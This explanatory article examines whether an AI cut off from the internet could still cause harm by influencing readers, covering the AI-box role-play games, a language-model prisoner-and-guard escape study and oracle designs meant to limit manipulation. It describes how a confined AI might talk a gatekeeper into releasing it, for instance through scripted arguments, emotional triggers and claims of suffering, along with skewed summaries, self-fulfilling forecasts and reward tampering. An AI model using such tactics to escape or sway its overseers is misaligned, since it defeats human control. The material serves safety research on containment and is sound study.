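# Can an AI system isolated from the internet still cause serious harm by influencing people?

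## What isolation blocks and what it leaves open

An isolated AI system has no network connection, so it cannot send an email, move money or attack another computer. It can affect the world only through the people who read its output. Writers on AI safety call this boxing. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines a boxed AI as one that cannot interact with the world "save for limited communication with its human liaison". Supporters of boxing have often assumed that such a system would do no harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers and users did not intend. Critics respond that a person who reads the output, such as the liaison, may believe it and act on it. This argument became widely known through a role-played dialogue in 2002, in which a man playing a boxed AI persuaded his guard to release him.

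For years the question looked academic, because developers were giving their models more access to the internet. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of the race to build superhuman AI, called boxing "rather quaint". Then, in October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its most capable ("frontier") models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access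 in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Both companies' restrictions apply to training or testing, not to the products they sell. Technical isolation failed in several incidents in 2026, but this section considers what can still go wrong when it holds.

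### Degrees of isolation

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from every outside network. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, adds that data may cross the gap only by hand, under human control. His example is a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Stock markets, armed forces and power companies rely on air gaps, as TechTarget's *air gapping* notes. In the most famous attack on air-gapped machines, employees are thought to have brought in the Stuxnet worm, which targeted industrial control systems, on infected thumb drives they had found or received as free gifts.

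OpenAI's new arrangement is looser than that. Its models train on a large stock of saved web pages instead of the live web. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that a true air gap would require research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth the cost.

A system's influence on people depends less on its network connections than on who sees its output. The output channel is whatever carries the system's answers to people, such as a text screen, a printed report, or a light that shows yes or no. A reader is anyone who reads those answers, including operators, reviewers, employees and customers. A gatekeeper is a reader who can release the system. Some designs narrow the channel on purpose, such as an oracle, which is an AI system built only to answer questions.

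The strictest form of isolation allows no output at all. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine computers under a dozen metres of concrete that nobody may approach, and they call such a system safe but useless. The classic case in the literature is a system with a single reader, where safety depends entirely on that person's judgement. A team of readers can compare notes and notice when a colleague starts to behave oddly, but a larger team is also more likely to include someone who is easy to sway. The loosest form is an offline product with many users, such as a model that runs on customers' laptops or inside an organisation's closed network, as some deployed models do. Thousands of people may read the same model's answers even though no copy is connected to the internet.

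A cloud chatbot without tools resembles an isolated system in that it cannot browse, run programs or contact anyone else, so it affects its user through text alone. But its text travels over the internet, so it can reach a huge number of people. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in Asia, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, according to *Artificial Influence* (2023), a conference paper on AI-driven persuasion. The operator can also collect the conversations and use them to improve later versions. Such chatbots therefore provide good evidence about how a conversation can affect the person in it, but much weaker evidence about how far an isolated system's influence would spread.

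### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about an isolated system has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A system is useful only if somebody reads its output.
2. Reading can change what people believe and do.
3. Readers can do things that the system cannot: walk into a room, sign an order, pay a supplier, plug in a cable.
4. So isolation limits the system's own acts and leaves its readers' acts as free as before.

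Anyone who wants an isolated AI system to produce a cure for a disease or a new technology has to let some of its output reach people. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that asking the system to invent a technology already gives it a very rich channel of influence.

The second has support from cases that don't involve AI. Books have no network connection either, but *Silent Spring*, which was about the pesticide DDT, contributed to the chemical's eventual ban. *Artificial Influence* pairs that example with Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which he wrote to win support for socialism but which led readers to demand food safety standards. Text can influence people strongly without producing the result the writer wanted, which limits any plan that depends on a reader doing one particular thing. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised four experiments with 6,923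 people, in which AI text was more persuasive than expert human persuaders on policy questions and on how much people might give to charity.

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and it includes honest argument. Manipulation, a narrower term, means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, without giving them reasons they can examine. The second premise and the conclusion do not depend on manipulation or on intent. *Artificial Influence* likewise defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it.

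Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the third premise with a woman called Alice, the only person the AI may talk to. If Alice is to build something that no human could have designed, she will have to carry out many steps she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act in the physical world through her. She may be perfectly loyal and careful and still do damage, because she cannot tell what her work is for. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that people misread this as a claim about hypnotic powers over paranoid guards, although they do think a sufficiently smart AI could talk its way past such a guard.

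They then go further than the fourth step and argue that people lose the safety of isolation once they let the system affect the world in order to use it. That follows if the system is misaligned and nobody can check its answers, which is what they expect of a superhuman inventor. It follows far less clearly for answers that a reader can verify, such as a mathematical proof that a separate program checks line by line. Much of the disagreement about isolated systems is over how many useful answers can be checked. The fourth step holds either way, but it establishes only that harm is possible, and how much harm occurs is an empirical question.

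### Five routes to harm

An isolated AI system can cause harm in five ways through the people who read its output. Each needs its own threshold for what counts as "serious", since nearly every text influences somebody a little.

| Route | A plain example | What would count as serious |
|---|---|---|
| A reader releases the system | A technician comes to see the system as a prisoner and connects it to the internet | The system is misaligned and capable enough to do lasting damage once online |
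| A reader acts for the system | An engineer builds a device to the system's design without understanding every part | Death, injury or large-scale destruction by the reader's hands |
| A reader takes a skewed decision | A summary omits the evidence against a military strike, and a commander orders it | Loss of life, or a loss that the institution cannot reverse |
| The text harms the reader | A man with paranoid beliefs talks every night to a program that agrees with him, and stops taking his medication | Suicide, a psychotic episode or lasting ruin |
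| A reader passes the content on | An employee posts a false cancer cure that an offline assistant wrote | Many people come to harm, or a dangerous recipe reaches someone who uses it |

Release has received most of the attention. It ends the isolation, so its worst outcome is the worst the system could do with a connection. The other four routes leave the barrier intact throughout, and a security audit of the machine would find nothing wrong.

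An AI system could use social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or help, to get someone to release it or act on its behalf. The usual accounts of this involve a misaligned system pursuing some aim. The other routes to harm don't require an aim. An omission in a summary may be an ordinary mistake, and a program that agrees with a paranoid man may be showing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Looking only for systems pursuing an aim would miss these cases, which are the ones today's models could most easily produce.

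### What isolation takes away

Isolation still limits an AI a great deal, which alarming accounts of boxed AI tend to leave out. The essay *levels of superpersuasion*, also on LessWrong, compares this to chess, where a program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. Similarly, intelligence can't make up for every input and output that isolation removes. Five of these matter most.

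- Reach. Personality cults in history depended on "a poster on every street corner", in the essayist's phrase, and a system in a box has no posters. Persuading a whole population person by person also requires access to the population, which the owner of the system can refuse. An offline product gives some of this reach back.
- Live information about its targets. Personal data makes persuasion more effective, and an isolated system has only its training data, the files on its machine and whatever its readers type. That last source can be generous. In a study of Replika, another companion chatbot, which *Artificial Influence* cites, users moved quickly to sharing intimate details of their lives.
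- Feedback from trying messages on many people. An online service can adjust its wording in the light of millions of earlier conversations. Xiaoice's developers optimised it for the length of its conversations, and it averaged 23 turns per session, against nine in text exchanges between humans. A system with one reader learns only from that reader, who may remember the attempts that failed.
- Money. Much human persuasion is an exchange in which an employer pays a salary or a friend returns a favour. A boxed system can offer neither cash nor status. It can offer good advice, and the essayist concedes that the role of trusted adviser is a strong basis for influence in itself.
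- Tools. Without email, accounts or programs that act on other machines, the system cannot pose as a colleague, forge a second source or fill a forum with invented supporters. The reader sees one voice and knows which machine it comes from. He can also switch off the screen and leave.

An AI model isolated from the internet keeps some of its persuasive advantages. It does not tire, it can continue a conversation for as long as the reader likes, and it can draft many replies and pick the one most likely to persuade. In the experiments that Clark summarised, the AI's advantage came from deploying large quantities of information quickly, and coached human experts could match it once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. An air gap does not impose those limits, so an operator who wanted that protection would also have to restrict the speed and length of the model's output.

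### Influence, power and checks

How much harm results depends on the size of the influence, the power of the reader and the checks on that reader.

Most persuasion experiments report the size of an attitude change in percentage points, where one point is one step on a scale from 0 to 100. If a conversation moves an official's support for a policy from 30 to 35, the official will probably decide as before. The same five-point shift among a million users would move many of them from opposing the policy to supporting it. Small average effects are therefore a worry mainly when a system reaches many people, and isolation reduces that reach. A system with one reader can usually do serious harm through persuasion only if it has a large effect on that reader or the reader is already close to the decision.

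Opinions differ on how strong an AI's influence over people could get. *levels of superpersuasion* sets out a scale that runs from a poor salesman, through an ordinary person, a charismatic leader and hypnotic influence, to complete control of behaviour. The essayist would be surprised by anything beyond a charismatic leader who can address each follower individually, and largely agrees with the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no ten words could make him kill himself. The evidence for the higher levels is thin. But the scale measures only influence, and a skewed summary could cause serious harm without any charisma if the person reading it makes important decisions.

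Rasputin, one of the essay's examples, shows why the reader's position matters so much. He had no army or office. His influence over the Tsar and Tsarina of Russia owed much to their belief that he could heal their son, and to the Tsarina's isolation at court. He needed to convince few people because those two held so much power. Outsiders he had not won over ended his influence by murdering him. According to the same essay, prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison, so holding a human-level intelligence in a box is not too hard. The point about prisons is fair, but prisons have shifts, supervisors and several locked doors, so they do not depend on one guard's willpower. A lone gatekeeper who could connect the AI to a network has none of these safeguards unless somebody provides them.

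## The AI-box experiment: persuading a gatekeeper by text

The claim that a confined AI would escape is older than the AI-box experiment that made it famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called confining a superhuman intelligence "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who believed that people could confine such machines with built-in rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house with only a thin data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge argued that over a few such years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

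The prisoner analogy depends only on the prisoner thinking faster than his masters. But thinking faster doesn't give him new facts about the outside world, and his advice frees him only if his masters follow it without realizing what it will lead to.

Nine years later, Yudkowsky went further and argued that a superhuman AI could talk its guard into letting it out, without needing to hide its escape in good advice.

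### From a dialogue to a test

Yudkowsky sets out the dispute as a short dialogue. A supporter of boxing proposes sealed hardware with a single communication channel to the programmers. A critic answers that an AI well beyond human ability would persuade the programmers to release it, because "Humans are not secure." The supporter can't imagine any words that would have this effect on him, and says he can always just say no. So the critic offers to play the AI in a private chat, and to pay the supporter $10 if he fails to persuade him.

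The test is asymmetric by design because a human plays the AI. If the human persuades the gatekeeper to let him out, a more capable persuader should find it easier, but if he fails, the result doesn't show whether an AI would fail too.

Yudkowsky played his first two games with only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He wrote the full protocol afterwards. He had kept to the AI player's half of it in both games of his own accord, and he wished that he had thought of the gatekeeper's half earlier. The main rules are these:

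1. The players talk by text for an agreed minimum time, and Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours. The AI player cannot lose before that time is up.
2. One person plays the gatekeeper, who has both the power and the authority to release the AI. He may not consult friends or insist that the AI address a committee.
3. The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation. He may not make demands that nobody could act out. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that here it is, and both then treat the cure as real. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.
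4. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code.
5. The AI player may lie, flatter and threaten within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world apart from the agreed stake.
6. Only a deliberate decision to release the AI counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. Nor does persuading him to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine or to allow limited access to the internet.
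7. Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The gatekeeper can resist however he likes, including by being illogical, refusing to be convinced or dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking. Rule 6 also excludes Vinge's escape route, since the AI does not win by giving advice that would free it in practice.

### Who won and who lost

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both released Yudkowsky.

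People who had heard about these games then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could do the same to them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that he checked that they could afford the loss and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He thought these gatekeepers were curious rather than sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them. The gatekeeper who released him later said that he had intended to be indifferent to the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Yudkowsky has revealed only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

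Other people played the game on LessWrong, the most persistent being the pseudonymous user Tuxedage, who lost as the AI in January 2013. That September, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. He had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper had to consider what the AI wrote, and could not type "k" after every line or browse other websites. He lost two more games within the month, and at the end of the year he put his record at three wins and three losses. He advised AI players to write a script beforehand, use arguments the gatekeeper has never met and look for the emotional trigger that works on that person. Even so, he thought gatekeepers should win by default and called any exception "a statistical anomaly".

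After some reflection, SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, no longer stood by the decision and described the experience as a phase that the conversation had brought on. If this had involved a real AI instead of a game, the AI would already have been out by the time SoundLogic reconsidered.

Most winning conversations remain secret. One exception is the log in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015), published with the gatekeeper's consent. It includes a missing stretch that the two players rebuilt from memory. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had put his chance of losing at 0%. The AI in this game meant well but suffered from its confinement. Its main argument was that keeping a thinking being cut off from the world is cruel and in time damages the being's ability to think. The staff could get round the damage by restarting it from a backup, it argued, but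 then it could not know whether they had already done so, perhaps many times.

Tarwedge had planned to wait until time ran out, but he became absorbed in the argument, ran out of answers and released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. He had not looked at the time, and under the agreed rules he had already won at two and a half hours. A third person who reviewed the game still counted it as a victory for the AI. Her main worry was that the agreed backstory, in which competent engineers had built the system, might have made Tarwedge more trusting.

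*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, by Datawitch, describes the same surprise from the gatekeeper's side. Datawitch at first dismissed a challenge from a housemate called Ra because losing seemed impossible, but typed the words releasing the AI after about four hours. They staked no money and did not announce the game in advance. Ra also knew Datawitch far better than a stranger would.

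Some AI players have failed less dramatically. One threatened to send the gatekeeper hours of disgusting text, but the gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged" and the player eventually gave up. Another lost after two hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who acted like a government office, declaring requests illegal and leaving to check with imaginary colleagues. Although it didn't count as an escape under Yudkowsky's rules, this player still obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals, round-the-clock video from people's phones and the release of microscopic robots into the atmosphere.

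### Which player the rules favour

A real laboratory would have no reason to copy the rules that help the AI player most. It could divide the authority to release the system among several people, and it could allow or order a gatekeeper to walk away from the screen. After their game, pinkgothic thanked Tarwedge and said he would make a great gatekeeper in real life, where he would have time to step away, breathe and consult other people. *LLM Wardens* (2026) examines a related safeguard, in which a third party oversees a persuasive conversation.

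The AI player's control over the facts is also a large advantage. In the game, a cancer cure works because the player says it does, whereas a real gatekeeper could have a laboratory test it. A real gatekeeper who took a week to think would also have the full week to reconsider, and SoundLogic's change of mind suggests that a delay alone might stop some releases.

Other rules put the AI player at a disadvantage, and the player is only human and has just a few hours. Datawitch points out that a real gatekeeper might face the system in eight-hour shifts, day after day, and that the system might have read years of the gatekeeper's private messages. The rules also ban real offers. A boxed system that had designed a working drug could show it to a gatekeeper whose child was ill, while a human player can only claim that the drug exists. The rule against trickery excludes what may be the easiest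 way out, which is to have a loyal helper like Alice build something she does not understand.

The AI player's largest advantage comes from the situation rather than the rules, since no dangerous system is actually being released. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and some pride, and he knows this throughout. With a real system he would have far more reason to refuse, but he might also have more reason to agree if the system could cure a real disease. Nobody can tell from the games how these differences balance. Yudkowsky described the contest as an attempt to settle a disputed question, and did not present it as fair.

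He also suggested variants that would come closer to a real institution, though he said that he did not have the time to run them:

- A committee plays the gatekeeper, and the AI has to convince all of its members or a majority.
- A single gatekeeper simulates a committee.
- The gatekeeper is someone who can physically release the AI but has no right to, such as a janitor with a phone.
- Each committee member can release the AI alone but has the right to do so only with the others. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and that member may report the conversation to the rest, truthfully or not.
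- The AI also wins if it tricks the gatekeeper into accepting a harmful gift, with a third person as judge.

The version with secret conversations is the most informative of these, because LessWrong users disagree about whether having more gatekeepers helps. Some think a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to persuade than one person. Others expect an AI to play the members against each other, for example by convincing each that someone else is about to give in. Requiring several people to agree offers little protection if any one of them can release the AI anyway.

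### How much the results prove

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Even if those games were a random sample of all possible games, the result would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He won both games played for small stakes and one of the three played for large stakes, which fits the idea that gatekeepers hold out when they have more to lose. But three wins spread at random over the five games would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

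The games are also not a random sample. At the time of his first protocol, Yudkowsky agreed to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI might persuade them. The games were a sensible way to answer those people, but they reveal little about how a trained guard who knows how manipulation works would respond. SoundLogic agreed to play partly out of curiosity about what argument could possibly work, and an AI player can exploit a curious gatekeeper more easily than a bored one. Most known players also came from a single online community. One commenter on Tuxedage's report wondered whether its members were too willing to take arguments seriously, a weakness most people don't share.

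Reporting adds a further bias, because a gatekeeper who just says no for two hours has little to report. One commenter on Datawitch's account had won this way and suspected that many such games go unreported. In 2013 Tuxedage believed that he and Yudkowsky were the only AI players who had ever won, out of a great many games, until somebody told him of another win. Nobody knows how many games have been played, so nobody can calculate how often gatekeepers give in.

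Secrecy is the hardest problem to get around. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that anyone who read a winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them and would feel safe, even though a different argument might have worked. The players also need privacy to be frank. Datawitch said things to Ra that no gatekeeper would want to see in public, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently if they hadn't expected it to stay private.

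But secrecy also hides what kind of argument won. An AI player might tell the gatekeeper that a reported escape would make the public take the dangers of AI seriously. A gatekeeper who shares that worry might agree because he knows that he isn't releasing a real AI, so no real system could use that argument. Sceptics have raised this possibility for years, and one proposed that a trusted third person read the log and report only whether the AI player used an argument of this sort or a bribe. Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic has been checked only to a limited extent, by another user who read the log and confirmed that both had followed the rules. The log that pinkgothic published is better evidence, because anyone can see that the argument concerned the AI's suffering, which a real system could also bring up.

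Some later writers have treated the games as stronger evidence than they are. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on confining an AI with general abilities, cites Yudkowsky's wins and the replications, but its summary omits the losses. It concludes from these results that above some level of intelligence, people should not hold two-way conversations with an AI they don't trust. This is a reasonable precaution, since a single release could be enough to cause serious harm. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), which considers whether people could safely examine an AI sent by aliens, goes much further. It calls even well-designed boxes "useless" and takes it as established that a sufficiently intelligent AI will persuade or trick its keepers, which a few chats between people cannot show.

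The games do count against the belief that started the argument, that a person can always just say no. Tarwedge and Datawitch both thought they could not lose, yet both let the AI out when it was played by someone with no superhuman abilities. Many equally confident gatekeepers have held out. One commenter offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get past him, and he may well have been right. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to who will refuse, and an organisation that relies on a gatekeeper's own assurance could be let down. The games can't show how common it is for confident gatekeepers to give in.

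### Language models as prisoner and guard

An obvious improvement would be to have a language model play the AI in a fixed number of games against human gatekeepers recruited from outside the debate, and to publish every result. No such study seems to have appeared since 2024. Participants in the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) were not told whether they were talking to a machine, whereas a gatekeeper always knows.

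The nearest substitute used language models for both parts. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model act as a prisoner and another as a guard, in a simulated jail inspired by the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. The guard had to keep order, while the prisoner had nine messages to achieve its goal, which was either an extra hour in the yard or escape. Human annotators judged whether the prisoner had succeeded. Two of the five models confused their roles so often that the researchers dropped them, which left 1,200 conversations.

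| Model | Prisoner won yard time | Prisoner won escape | Prisoner never argued for escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5.0% | 68.1% |
| Orca2 | 23.0% | 6.5% | 47.9% |

The guards agreed to the small request far more readily than to the large one. Escape was rare partly because the prisoners seldom tried for it. Among those that did try, the success rate works out to roughly 37% for Llama3, 16% for Command-r and 12% for Orca2, although the Llama3 figure rests on fewer than 20 conversations. Successful prisoners mostly persuaded the guard within their first three messages, whereas human gatekeepers describe being worn down slowly. The guard's assigned personality also affected the outcome.

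Even the lowest escape rate would matter if the guard had to repeat the conversation many times. At 3.4% per conversation, twenty conversations would give about an even chance of at least one escape, if they were independent. But the rate may not apply to people. These models are far weaker than today's, the prisoner was not playing an AI, and a model that gives in to another model after three messages is doubtful evidence of how a human guard would respond.

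## Oracle designs that limit what an isolated AI can say

If some gatekeepers give in to what an AI writes, one response is to restrict what it can write. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the conflict this creates between safety and usefulness. He considered running an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. Such a system would be safe, but he concluded that a perfect seal would be pointless, because the AI is no use to anyone until somebody at least observes it, and whatever they observe can affect them.

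Chalmers also wanted to limit the information an AI receives. He argued that an AI that had read human texts could model human psychology and might get its observers to release it through its behaviour alone, without addressing them. He thought a superintelligence that tried to leave would almost certainly succeed, but that confinement was still worthwhile for earlier and weaker systems. Today's language models don't meet his condition, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

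Oracles are AI systems that can only answer questions. They are an attempt at a compromise, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach (*Thinking inside the box*, 2012). An oracle might offer bribes, make threats, feign benevolence, or give answers that change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. In 2014 Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. This would catch one manipulative oracle among honest ones. It offers less protection if all the oracles share a hidden aim, since each might work out what the others would answer.

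Later designs restrict how much an answer can convey, or remove what the system gains by influencing its readers.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping, and could write at least one thing that would get it released. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list that people wrote in advance. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no". If nothing on the list would lead to its release, the oracle cannot escape by answering.

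The amount an oracle can say can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a single yes/no choice, and each extra bit doubles the number of options. A choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits, because ten doublings make 1,024. English text carries roughly one bit per character, since much of each word is predictable from what came before. A 300-word answer has about 1,800 characters including spaces, so it carries about 1,800 bits, 180 times as much as the choice among 1,000 options. People could check all 1,000 options before switching the oracle on, but they couldn't check every possible 300-word answer, because the number of them has more than 500 digits.

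Limiting an AI to messages of human length, as researchers did in one persuasion experiment, restricts it far less than making it choose from a list of answers. Asking the oracle to justify its choice gives the reader some reasons to examine, but it also lets the oracle choose its own words again.

For questions that need a more general answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, and it depends on the question. If a commander asks whether to attack, a one-bit answer is enough to start a war. Short answers limit how well an oracle can argue, but they don't reduce the importance of the decisions readers let it make. The design therefore protects well against an oracle persuading people to release it or writing text that harms its reader, but much less well against it skewing decisions.

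A low-bandwidth oracle could predict, for example, which of 1,000 companies' shares will do best next week. It would score 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and something in between for the rest. It could also recommend one research project from a list. People would fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They could judge the results by their own opinion, without defining success in advance. But the oracle could not propose a project that wasn't on the list, and new ideas are a large part of what people would want from a superhuman inventor.

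People read these answers before the oracle gets its score, so a prediction can fulfil itself. If the oracle names a share, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Questions are worst when naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. If an oracle were asked which bank will fail first, its answer could cause that bank to fail, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. The oracle would then have caused serious harm without escaping, even though people had approved the answer in advance.

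Combining answers can also undo the protection. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 options, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. The combined answer could be any of 1,024 messages, and nobody has checked that all of them are safe. If the designers can't score either oracle until they have both halves, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The safe procedure is to check the first half, score the oracle that gave it, and shut that oracle down before consulting the next.

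A single oracle raises the same problem if its reward depends on many answers. Together, 180 answers of 10 bits each can carry as much information as a 300-word letter. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to maximize only the score for its next answer, so it gains nothing by spreading a message over several.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, changes the oracle's incentive instead of limiting its possible answers. After the oracle answers, there is a small chance that a random process hides the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system then waits for the actual outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and scores the oracle. If the answer is not hidden, the oracle scores zero and shuts down before people read it.

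Let *p* be the probability of erasure, *F* the quantity that people want to know, *o* the oracle's answer and *S*(*F*, *o*) the score for accuracy. Then:

Expected score = *p* × (average of *S*(*F*, *o*) when the answer is erased) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The oracle cannot raise its expected score by influencing readers. The first term covers cases where nobody has read the answer, so the answer cannot affect *F*. The second term covers the only cases where readers can react to the answer, and it is zero whatever the oracle writes.

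The scoring rule also has to reward honesty, and minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², does this. Its average in the erased cases is −(*m* − *o*)² − *v*, where *m* and *v* are the average and variance (spread) of *F* when nobody reads the answer. The oracle cannot change *m* or *v*, so its best answer is *m*.

Suppose a share price will average 50, with a variance of 100, if nobody reads the oracle's forecast. A forecast of 50 would change nothing if people read it, but a forecast of 20 would cause a panic that takes the price to exactly 20. There is a 1% chance that the forecast is erased before anyone reads it.

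| Forecast | Price if people read it | Expected score if people read every answer | Expected score of the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 on average | −100 | −1 |
| 20 | Exactly 20 | 0 | −10 |

An ordinary oracle is scored on what happens after people read its forecast, so it scores better if its forecast of 20 causes the panic. The same forecast would lower a counterfactual oracle's score, because that oracle is scored only when nobody reads the forecast and there is no panic.

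Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not, because those forecasts had changed the profits. An oracle scored on the forecasts people read could have removed that error by forecasting 10.5 for this company, which would have raised its profit to 10.5. The counterfactual design avoids this kind of manipulation by scoring only unread forecasts, but its forecasts describe a world slightly different from the real one.

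A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acts on them. An emergency planner, for example, needs to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody read the oracle's warning. The oracle is much less suited to predicting what will happen if people follow its advice.

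The automatic system must also be able to check the answer when nobody has read it. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, they will get useful information only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. A number such as a share price is easy to score, but there is no comparable rule for scoring a page of strategic advice. If two answers would get the same score, the oracle has no incentive to choose the less harmful one.

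Combining answers is less of a problem here. People can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, provided that one random event erases all the answers or none. But after an erasure, they must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

That rule could be hard to keep in an emergency, when people would most need the erased answer. Lowering the probability of erasure makes this rarer but gives the oracle less feedback to learn from. At 1%, only about one question in 100 would produce a score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so nobody would have to throw away a real answer.

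The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot affect the random process or tamper with the scoring, and has no goal other than a good score. Even then, it rules out only the incentive to manipulate. An honest forecast that a bank will fail could still start a run on other banks.

### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

A forecasting oracle cannot work through a problem with someone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that can hold a conversation and attempt any task that a person can score. They call it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, where "myopic" means short-sighted. It works as follows:

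1. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. It has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave while the door is shut.
2. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI receives zero for any steps that remain.
4. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise its reward for the current episode only.

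Anything the operator does outside happens after BoMAI's rewards for that episode are final, so BoMAI gains nothing by persuading him to connect it to a network or build a machine for it. Cohen and colleagues include him to score tasks that no program can score, such as constructing a good argument, rather than to guard BoMAI.

The weakness is that BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could learn this wrongly. It might come to expect the reward that the operator gives, or whatever number is in the computer's memory. Both fit its experience equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI learned the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the memory. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues penalise explanations that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Tracking the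 outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so a severe enough penalty should favour explanations in which outside events don't affect the reward.

They prove two results about what happens in the long run. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes and does so less and less often. And the probability that BoMAI eventually stops seeing any benefit in affecting the outside world approaches 100% as the memory penalty becomes more severe. The safety result needs several assumptions:

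- The true explanation of the world is among those that BoMAI considers. To satisfy this, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could actually run it.
- Any sufficiently accurate explanation that gives BoMAI a reason to affect the outside world needs more memory than the true one. As support, Cohen and colleagues found that the better learning programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is a long way from the claim that the proof needs.
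- The room is as well sealed as the design says, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

Neither result establishes how soon BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the argument is informal.

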